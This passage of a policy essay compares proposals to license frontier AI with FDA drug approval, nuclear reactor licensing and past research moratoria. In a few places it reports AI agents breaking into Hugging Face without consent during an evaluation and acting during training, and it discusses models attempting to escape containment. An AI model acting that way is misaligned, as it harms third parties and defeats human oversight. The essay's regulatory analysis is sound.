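The same year, the physician William Wardell showed that many new drugs had reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the drug lag. But the amendments were probably not the only cause of the decline in new drugs. Henry Grabowski and colleagues reported in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it had also fallen threefold in Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove effectiveness. Some of the decline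 that Peltzman blamed on the law may therefore have happened anyway.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. The fees may also weaken the FDA's independence because, as the AI Now Institute objects, the agency has to present its budgets to the companies it regulates.

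The best level of caution depends on the disease. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how high a chance of approving a useless drug regulators should accept to minimize total harm. The usual limit in a single trial is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the answer was about 24 to 28 percent, and for prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent. A single standard of proof can be too strict for one product and too lax for another.

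Economists could measure the drug lag in the United States by comparing approval dates there with those in Britain, which approved drugs sooner. If every country joined an AI moratorium, there would be no country outside it to compare with. Campaigners and critics could go on arguing about the harm caused by delay with very little evidence on either side.

### One trial instead of two

For decades, the FDA generally interpreted "substantial evidence" to mean two successful pivotal trials, the main studies that support an approval. In 1997, Congress allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related drug. In 2020, more than half of new medicines reached the market with a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

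In February 2026, two senior FDA officials made one pivotal trial the default for drug approval. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and argued that biologists now understand much better how drugs work. They acknowledged the statistical case for two trials, since a useless drug passes one by luck 250 times in 10,000 but passes two only about six times.

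How much a second trial matters depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose a trial detects 90 percent of the drugs that work. If one candidate in ten works, 20 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial will be useless, compared with less than 1 percent of those that pass two. If half of the candidates work, less than 3 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial will be useless. Prasad and Makary in effect believe that modern companies are closer to the second case. They also point out that two badly designed trials can produce the same error, in which case the second adds little.

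Former FDA officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In June, the agency announced follow-up draft guidance in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). The draft might in practice require the agency to justify asking for a second trial, according to *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The draft also allows the usual 2.5 percent limit to vary with how likely the drug seemed, before the trial, to work.

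The statute did not change in 2026. A legislature that wrote "safe and effective" into the condition for lifting an AI moratorium would therefore leave much of the standard of proof to the agency, which could tighten or loosen it later without another vote.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Carpenter returned to the subject in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), written with Carson Ezell. They define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product on the basis of required experiments. They doubt that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI, mainly because the product is hard to define, nobody knows all the possible harms or how likely they are, the harms may spread, and many different companies may adapt and use the same model. They don't reject the idea altogether, and think regulators could learn from milder rules first while researchers improve the tests.

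The AI Now Institute calls an FDA for AI a "blunt metaphor". It thinks FDA-style approval would work best for particular applications, because a regulator can check whether a product does one job safely and well. It may be impossible to list in advance all the harms of the general model underneath. For those models, the institute suggests that banking rules, which try to stop one failure from bringing down the whole system, might be a better guide.

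It also finds two lessons that AI policy tends to neglect. Companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked before the FDA existed, and the need for approval gave them one. Regulators also need evidence of benefit, because they can't weigh a risk against a vague promise of innovation.

*Certified Safe* proposes a way to implement the approval system, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large computation threshold, and would have to describe the model, the schedule, the abilities it expected and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would design an experiment to test each one. The regulator would allow release only if the model met every requirement. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet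 knows how to write a complete list, and that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally.

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. The same year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. This voluntary stage is weaker than the 1938 Act, which gave officials 60 days and the power to refuse a drug. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US.

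In June, President Trump signed an order for a framework giving the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Two months later, De Mooy (2026) complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials had published no criteria. She wants public thresholds and fixed timelines. Drug makers, by contrast, get written reasons for a clinical hold and a deadline for an answer.

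In November, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an international authority modelled on drug control. Companies would have to submit evidence of a model's likely benefits and harms before releasing it, according to Libnanews' *AI*. Hinton wants control of the technology but does not call for abandoning it. He thinks AI should face requirements at least as strict as the FDA's, which he says can cost a company about a billion dollars.

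The analyst Alan Al-Qareh objected in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date after six months. He also fears that only the richest companies could afford approval, and would rather make developers buy insurance from firms that assess their models. His point about speed is good if a single country requires approval, but much weaker against a worldwide halt, because a model goes out of date only when somebody is allowed to train a better one.

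### Four differences between AI and drugs

Drug researchers can begin with a few volunteers. In London in 2006, six men took an experimental antibody called TGN1412 and became critically ill within hours. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, so the animal tests had failed to predict the danger. But all six men survived, and the researchers stopped the trial before giving the drug to anyone else. AI companies can limit early access in a similar way, as OpenAI did with Astra's full hacking abilities. This works for ordinary faults and for misuse by customers, but less well for a system that can act outside the test. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

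A drug trial also has a defined endpoint, such as the number of patients alive after five years. An AI tutor could have one too, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. To assess the risk of loss of control, regulators would have to rely on what drug researchers call a surrogate endpoint, an easier measurement that is supposed to predict the one that matters. They might, for example, count a model's attempts to escape a restricted environment.

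Relying on a surrogate measure can go badly wrong in medicine. In the 1980s, the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors expected them to prevent deaths after heart attacks. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo, patients taking them died more than twice as often. The researchers could discover the mistake because they could count deaths. Nobody could check a surrogate for human extinction this way. Even for drugs, Arnold & Porter note, the FDA prefers in its 2026 draft to measure the real outcome when feasible.

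Most of a drug's harm falls on people who take it, who usually hope to benefit and can refuse. Exceptions include the children harmed by thalidomide and the spread of resistance to antibiotics. A dying patient can reasonably accept a 10 percent risk of being killed by a treatment, and the FDA can take such patients' interests into account, but an AI company can't accept that risk for everyone else. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, but a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. A dangerous AI model is also harder to withdraw than a drug. FDA inspectors could collect the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine in 1937, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a model that has leaked onto the internet.

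The last difference matters most for the campaigners' demand. American drug law bars companies from selling an unapproved drug but allows them to develop it. A chemist can make new molecules without asking the FDA, and the tests on them produce the evidence for approval. PauseAI would require a guarantee of safety before a developer trains a powerful model. Under such a rule, a drug company would have to prove a medicine safe before making any of it.

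PauseAI has a serious reason for stopping work earlier. An AI model can act while its developer is still training it, as one of OpenAI's agents did in September, whereas a molecule in a flask can't do anything on its own. Training a frontier model is therefore more like a human trial than chemistry.

Drug law allows human trials on much less evidence than it requires for sale. A similar rule for AI could let a developer train a slightly more capable model in a secure facility, with an approved plan and a regulator who could stop the run. *Certified Safe* proposes something like this by requiring permission before training. Such a rule would give PauseAI a way to allow the experiments that might eventually prove safety, but PauseAI would have to accept some risk in them instead of demanding a guarantee. Each increase in capability would also have to be small enough for people to survive a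 failure, as the volunteers did in the 2006 London drug trial.

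## Nuclear licensing as a model

Reactors resemble frontier AI more closely than drugs do in that an accident can harm people who never agreed to the risk. American law has required a licence for every commercial reactor since private companies entered the industry in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued the licences until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can deny an application without showing that the reactor design is dangerous. In 2022, for example, the NRC turned down the start-up Oklo because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and its reactor's safety systems.

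### Adequate protection

Before a reactor can operate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress never defined this level of safety and left the agency to decide what it means in practice, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The agency asks applicants for "reasonable assurance" that the reactor will not endanger the public. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this standard of proof "the hallmark" of many NRC safety rules.

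Neither phrase requires a guarantee. When opponents challenged the licence of the Maine Yankee plant, the case record, available on Justia, included a concession that nobody had proved its small radioactive discharges to be "completely without any risk". According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), the court still upheld the licence, finding enough evidence for reasonable assurance that such a small addition to natural radiation would not jeopardise public health.

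In 1985, the NRC adopted a rule on backfits, the safety improvements it orders at plants that already have a licence. The rule generally required the benefits of a backfit to justify its cost. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) explains that the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down and held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The judges added that adequate protection does not necessarily mean zero risk. Once a plant provides adequate protection, the NRC may weigh costs before ordering further improvements. The NRC rewrote the rule to comply in 1988 and later reported that the new version had survived a legal challenge.

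Suppose a new pump costs $50 million. If a plant can't provide adequate protection without it, the owner must buy the pump or shut the plant. If the plant is already safe enough, the NRC can decide that the pump isn't worth the money. An AI law like this would set a minimum level of safety that no economic benefit could outweigh, whereas the FDA can approve a dangerous drug because it helps patients. But the agency enforcing the AI law would still decide where the minimum lies. William Ostendorff, a former NRC commissioner whose principles the American Nuclear Society has published, stressed that the NRC has significant discretion over whether a plant provides adequate protection.

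### Build first, prove later

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder, a new type of reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The site was on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's expert advisers were at best noncommittal about the reactor's safety. The commission nevertheless issued a provisional construction permit that August, on condition that the company show the final design to be safe before operating it.

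Three labour unions objected, and in 1960 an appeals court agreed that the AEC needed the same definite finding of safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961).

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Nuclear Regulation*, started from the statute, in which Congress had planned separate steps for building and operating a reactor. Before construction, the AEC only needed reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. Brennan thought engineers might solve the remaining problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not consider the company's investment when deciding whether to let it operate the reactor. Even with a licence,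 the company could increase the power only in stages, each after a public hearing.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, called the majority's reading of the law "light-hearted" and thought it left the real decision too late. The AEC had acknowledged that nobody had yet established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. Douglas wrote that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a useless building.

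Both opinions accept that the AEC must establish safety before the reactor runs. The law requires officials to ignore the money already spent, and the opinions differ on whether they can. The AEC later licensed the reactor, Fermi 1. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The reactor shut down and nobody was hurt. Douglas's supporters could say that the AEC had approved a reactor prone to melting, and Brennan's supporters could say that the safeguards had worked.

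AI companies now spend far more before anyone judges their next models. An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 percent of it in contracts described as non-cancellable. An agency would know that ordering a long halt could bankrupt such a company. The piece therefore calls for a federal licence with pause orders that no supply contract could override.

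Brennan's approach would let companies build data centres before showing that the models they planned to train there were safe. Sanders's data centre bill would stop the construction as well. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so construction exposed Detroit to almost no danger. Training a frontier model, however, is more like running a reactor at low power, because the model can already act. The gradual increase in power that Brennan described would therefore fit training better than his rule about construction.

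### The probability of a meltdown

For two decades, regulators licensed reactors without calculating how likely an accident was. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection. In 1975, the government's Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a method for calculating the risk. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and draw an event tree, which branches at each safeguard according to whether it works.

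As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years. It needs power to cool the core, which contains the fuel. The backup diesel generators fail to start one time in 100. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core, but it fails one time in 10. If the core is damaged, the containment, a thick shell around the reactor, fails to hold back the radioactive material one time in 10.

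| Outcome after the outside supply fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The generators start and the core stays cool | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| The generators fail, but the steam pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| Both fail and the core is damaged, but the containment holds | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.000045 |
| Everything fails and radioactive material escapes | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.000005 |

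The last two rows add up to 0.00005, so this kind of accident damages the core about once in 20,000 years. Analysts draw similar trees for broken pipes, fires and earthquakes, then add the results.

Event trees partly avoid Butler and Finelli's problem with testing for very rare failures. Plant operators regularly start their diesel generators, so they can count how often the generators fail. Multiplying several measurable failure rates then gives an estimate of how likely an accident is, even if it has never happened at the plant.

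Multiplying the numbers is valid only if each one already accounts for the failures before it. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. If a flood that disables all the safeguards in the example occurs once in 1,000 years, that flood alone would cause core damage at a frequency of 0.001 per year, 20 times the total from the tree. The NRC's advisers warned in 1987 of "inevitable incompleteness in analysis", because analysts can't include an accident they haven't thought of.

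### The safety goals

The NRC decided how much risk to aim for after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which about half of a reactor's core melted. It adopted its safety goals in 1986. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. Two numbers give the goals a more definite meaning:

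- The risk that an average person close to the plant dies promptly in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
- The risk that people in the area die of cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of one in 2 million.

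These goals concern deaths, which are hard to calculate because they depend on the weather and on who lives nearby. In 1990, the NRC added a simpler benchmark, a probability of core damage below one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. For new designs, it also accepted a target that the containment fail in no more than one in 10 accidents that damage the core. The plant in the example would meet both if it had no other accidents.

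The example would not meet a third figure, which the NRC proposed in 1986. This figure limited large releases of radioactive material to less than one in a million reactor-years, and the example has a rate of five in a million. But the agency's staff could not find a workable definition of "large" and found the figure far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve. The NRC gave up on defining a large release in 1993.

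The world's reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That rate, about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the American benchmark. The comparison is unfair to modern American plants, since Chernobyl's design lacked a proper containment and operators everywhere have since learned from these accidents. But engineers can at least compare their calculations with some actual failures.

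The NRC does not make meeting the benchmark a condition for a licence, because it decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain to use as licensing standards. It uses the benchmark to judge whether its rules are strict enough, and assesses each plant mainly by whether it follows those rules. If an AI agency made a risk estimate, such as Tegmark's Compton constant, the sole condition for ending a halt, it would rely on such estimates more than the NRC does and have much less data to support them.

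### Amodei's 25 percent

Some AI developers have publicly estimated the chance of a catastrophe. *Common Dreams* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 percent. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, has put the chance of humanity's annihilation at 10 to 20 percent.

On paper, the NRC seems to accept nearly as high a risk. The United States has about 95 reactors. If each of them just meets the benchmark, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in 25 years is

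1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(95 × 25),

or about 21 percent. But the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a core without killing anyone. Amodei presumably has something incomparably worse in mind, although "really, really badly" does not specify what would happen or by when.

Comparing deaths gives a very different result. If Amodei's phrase meant that everyone would die at some point in the next 25 years, a 25 percent chance of that would give each person a yearly risk of about 1.1 percent, some 23,000 times what the first safety goal allows for people living near a reactor. This also compares Amodei's forecast with a limit on risk.

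The two figures also have different foundations. An engineer who adds a second steam pump to the plant in the example can recalculate the risk of core damage, and another engineer can check the result. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal judgment about the world as a whole. It has no event tree behind it, so nobody can apply it to a single model or work out how much a particular safeguard would reduce it. A regulator could not use it as a measurement, though it may still be a reason for caution, since Amodei knows the technology well and has a financial interest in reassuring people.

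### Did licensing become a ban?

A *Common Dreams* article argues that licensing made nuclear power safer without destroying the industry. Opponents of strict AI rules often see nuclear power as a warning instead, because Americans almost stopped building reactors.

Utilities cancelled every American reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for about three decades. Between 1997 and 2022, only one reactor started up, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, where construction had begun in 1973. Two more followed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

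The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rarely refused anyone a licence. Between 2012 and 2018, it licensed 14 large reactors, but companies finished only the two at Vogtle. They abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion and never seriously started building the other ten. Cheap natural gas and stagnant demand for electricity had made the unfinished reactors a poor investment, so for those at least, the licence was not the main obstacle.

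Besides refusing applications, a licensing system can deter companies from applying if they expect a long and expensive review. The rules also changed during construction. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered many design changes, and crews had to redo finished work while interest on the loans mounted. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, studied how such changes, known as backfitting, affected plants in the mid-1980s, when 86 reactors supplied about 15 percent of the country's electricity. Operators also complained that detailed rules distracted them from more serious safety problems. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reports that pressure from Congress led the NRC to adopt a new oversight system in 2000, based more on risk and performance.

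Construction costs had other causes too. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation may have indirectly caused some of the soft costs, since supervisors spend time documenting that work meets the rules, so the study doesn't fully separate the effects of regulation from other causes. In South Korea, which also licenses reactors, costs tended to fall as the industry gained experience.

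Utilities had already begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year until 1973 and much more slowly after the oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered. They cancelled coal plants as well. High interest rates then made any project that took ten years to build much more expensive.

Public opposition sometimes worked through the licensing process. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made evacuation planning a condition of a reactor's licence. A utility had finished building the Shoreham reactor on Long Island by the mid-1980s, but local officials refused to take part in the planning. The NRC granted a full licence in 1989, weeks after the utility had agreed with New York State to close the plant. Shoreham cost more than $5 billion and never sold any electricity commercially. Elsewhere, opponents turned to state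 law, as in California, which has had a moratorium on new reactors since 1976.

An expensive and unpredictable licensing process contributed to a near-halt in new reactors that Congress never voted for, though the history does not support the claim that licensing by itself amounted to a ban. A similar near-halt could happen with AI. But AI companies would have more reason than utilities did to keep applying for licenses, because a utility that gave up on a reactor could burn gas instead, while no other product replaces a much more capable AI model.

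### Deadlines for the regulator

Congress and two presidents have since tried to speed up reviews. In July 2024, President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which requires the NRC to license reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power. The NRC must reach a final decision within 25 months on certain applications to build an already licensed design beside an existing reactor.

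In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months. If the commission takes longer, it loses some of the fees it charges for the review, but the applicant still has no licence. Under the 1938 drug law, if the regulator missed its deadline, the company could start selling the drug. A deadline for an AI regulator could follow either model, and that choice matters more than the length of the deadline.

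The newer licensing rules also change what applicants have to show. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor, as the owners of Vogtle did. They have to settle most safety questions before construction, which is closer to what Douglas wanted and also protects investors from a refusal after they have paid for the plant. Another set of rules, Part 53, covers reactors of any type and relies more on overall safety targets and risk assessment, whereas the older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water.

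The 2025 order also told the NRC to reconsider its assumptions about radiation, The Atomic Show reported. The agency has long assumed that even the smallest dose adds to the risk of cancer, and has required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even those already well below the legal limit. Critics say this requirement has no natural stopping point. In a 2026 speech on its proposal to remove the requirement, the NRC denied that it was lowering safety standards.

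The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Regulations Must Be Credible, Predictable, Timely, and Proportionate to Risk* goes further, arguing that every NRC decision should take account of the harm from delay, including continued reliance on more dangerous or polluting energy. Bostrom makes the same argument about AI. Under the 1987 ruling, however, the NRC may not lower the minimum level of protection because of economic costs.

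Faster decisions also require enough reviewers. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, more than 400 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left in 2025, and only 63 people joined. The NRC said in another 2026 speech that it was "not a rubber stamp", and "adequate protection" is still the legal standard, but a smaller staff with less time may accept weaker evidence that an applicant has met that standard.

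### What AI regulators could borrow

Nuclear engineers can put an upper limit on the damage from many accidents, but nobody can calculate the maximum damage from an AI system that escapes human control. Engineers know the physics of a chain reaction well enough to predict how a core will behave when the coolant stops flowing, and they have decades of data on pumps and valves. The Fermi 1 reactor stood inside a steel shell designed to contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert witness thought likely. Even the Chernobyl accident, which forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, could not spread by copying itself.

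Some safety engineers think AI developers have not defined what they are trying to prove. A Japanese summary of a November 2026 interview describes an unnamed engineer who thinks "safe enough" has no clear meaning for AI. In the engineer's field, an assessment must consider how many people could die, and society must then decide how much of that risk it accepts. The engineer criticises large AI laboratories for using "safety" as it suits them and for discussing vague dangers instead of listing specific ones with a defence against each.

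The engineer is also sceptical of a pause, and finds it inconsistent to compare AI to nuclear weapons while dismissing the methods engineers developed to control nuclear risks. This is a fair challenge to anyone who uses the comparison only for effect. But two technologies can threaten similar harm even if the same calculations don't work for both. The lack of data also doesn't settle whether to pause, because that depends on who bears the burden of proof.

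Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, made a related criticism in 2023. Engineers assess a system for a defined use in a defined environment, and a general-purpose model has neither. She proposed that developers specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, as makers of self-driving cars do, and assess its hazards under those conditions. This could work for an AI tutor but would be harder for an agent with internet access, because it might leave the environment its developer had assessed.

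Other researchers have tried to adapt the nuclear methods themselves. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI, in which assessors systematically list a system's possible hazards and trace how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors can do this without trustworthy numbers, and they may find a path to harm that nobody had guarded. But if they have to guess the probability of each step, the overall probability is also a guess. On a path with four steps, an assessor who is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction at each step will be wrong by a factor of 81 overall.

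Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed an approach in 2024 that resembles the NRC's decision of 1990. They want developers to set limits on acceptable risk, but to use them mainly to choose which model capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Decisions to develop or release a particular model would then depend mostly on tests of those capabilities, because estimates of the total risk are too unreliable. Barten's suggested limit of 0.002 percent a year for loss of control could help developers choose those capabilities. It is a fifth of the NRC's benchmark for core damage, but 20 times the rate the agency once proposed as a benchmark for large releases.

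Regulators could also start with the approach the AEC used before anyone could calculate the probability of a meltdown. They would assume that a model will try to escape, and would require several barriers that each work even if the others fail. A developer would have to keep the barriers out of the model's reach and show that a single mistake, such as an unintended internet connection, could not defeat them all. Officials could inspect the barriers before training started and stop the run if one failed, although this would not prove that the model was safe.

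## Earlier moratoria that were to end on a condition

PauseAI wants to halt a whole activity until a condition is met, whereas drug and reactor regulators judge one product at a time. Scientists and governments have tried such halts before. Of the five described below, two ended within a little over three years, although the American government later revived one of them. Two have lasted for decades, and a legislature repealed the fifth even though its condition had not been met.

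### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so some biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape the lab and spread.

In July 1974, Paul Berg, James Watson and nine other scientists published a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have, or new combinations of antibiotic resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Researchers were to wait until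 they had "better evaluated" the hazards or developed "adequate methods" of preventing the molecules from spreading.

The word "or" made this condition much easier to meet, because biologists could resume without knowing how dangerous the molecules were if they could contain them. "Better evaluated" is also a modest standard, and at the end of the letter the group asked only for "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the potential danger that worried them, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

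They also planned how the halt could end. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. An international meeting was to follow early the next year. Other recombinant experiments could continue, although the group urged caution with animal DNA.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. About 150 scientists met as scheduled at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would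 still have to wait. In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

The halt therefore lasted about seven months, or nearly two years if counted until the guidelines were issued. The scientists had arguably satisfied the part of the condition about adequate methods, though some of these were still only plans, since no weakened strain had been approved when they met at Asilomar. Much of the evidence about the hazards came later. In 1979, for example, NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus hardly ever infected mice, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

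Most of the people who decided at Asilomar that the work could resume wanted to do it themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied with that. In July 1976, it halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. After months of hearings, the panel recommended that the work continue with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in early 1977.

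The guidelines have lasted much longer than the halt they replaced. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. For instance, virologists may make a virus more contagious to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

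The pause would end when the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. This condition did not require anyone to show that the experiments were safe. A federal advisory board would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference on them, and officials would then write the policy. Officials expected this to take less than a year. Meanwhile, researchers could still study natural viruses, and the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

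The process took 38 months. The advisory board delivered its final recommendations in May 2016, and the government adopted a review procedure and lifted the pause in December 2017. By then the NIH had exempted about half of the 21 projects it had originally stopped. Officials met their condition more than two years late, and missing the target date had no legal effect.

After the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory accident, President Trump revived the halt. In May 2025, he ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, which was supposed to take 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance".

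The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that makes pathogens more transmissible or revives extinct ones such as the 1918 influenza virus, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Researchers can still apply for funding for a project that might fall under the ban. The project then needs reviews of its risks and benefits, including one by an independent government-wide body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

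The 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remained suspended even after it adopted the policy, Huxiu reported in September. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too lax or too strict. The policy was scheduled to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

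The halts of 2014 and 2025 were to end on almost the same condition. The government that adopted the 2017 policy wanted to fund some of the research again, while the one that adopted the 2026 policy wanted to stop much of it. A halt with a procedural condition can thus end in a decision to make it permanent.

### California's reactors

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. In 1976, California barred new reactors until there was a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level nuclear waste and the federal government had approved it. The statute, reproduced by LegalFix, requires the state's Energy Commission to decide whether this condition is met and report its findings to the legislature. A companion section on storing and reprocessing spent fuel lets the commission keep processing applications during the halt, but not approve them,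 according to FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*.

The law exempted four reactors that utilities were already building. They started up between 1983 and 1986, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020), so the state gained nuclear power during the moratorium. But the law helped stop the planned Sundesert plant after the commission found in 1978 that nobody had yet demonstrated a way to dispose of the waste.

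Utilities challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The Court accepted that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but it held that California could refuse new reactors for economic reasons. Waste that could not be disposed of might fill the storage pools and force plants to close, at a high cost to customers. The Court would probably have struck down the law if California had given safety as its reason.

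A utility can't meet this condition by improving its reactor, because the federal government has to approve a method of disposal. In 1982 Congress promised that the government would start collecting spent fuel in 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. Finland has since built a deep repository for spent fuel, which suggests that engineers can solve the problem, but American politicians have not agreed on where to put one.

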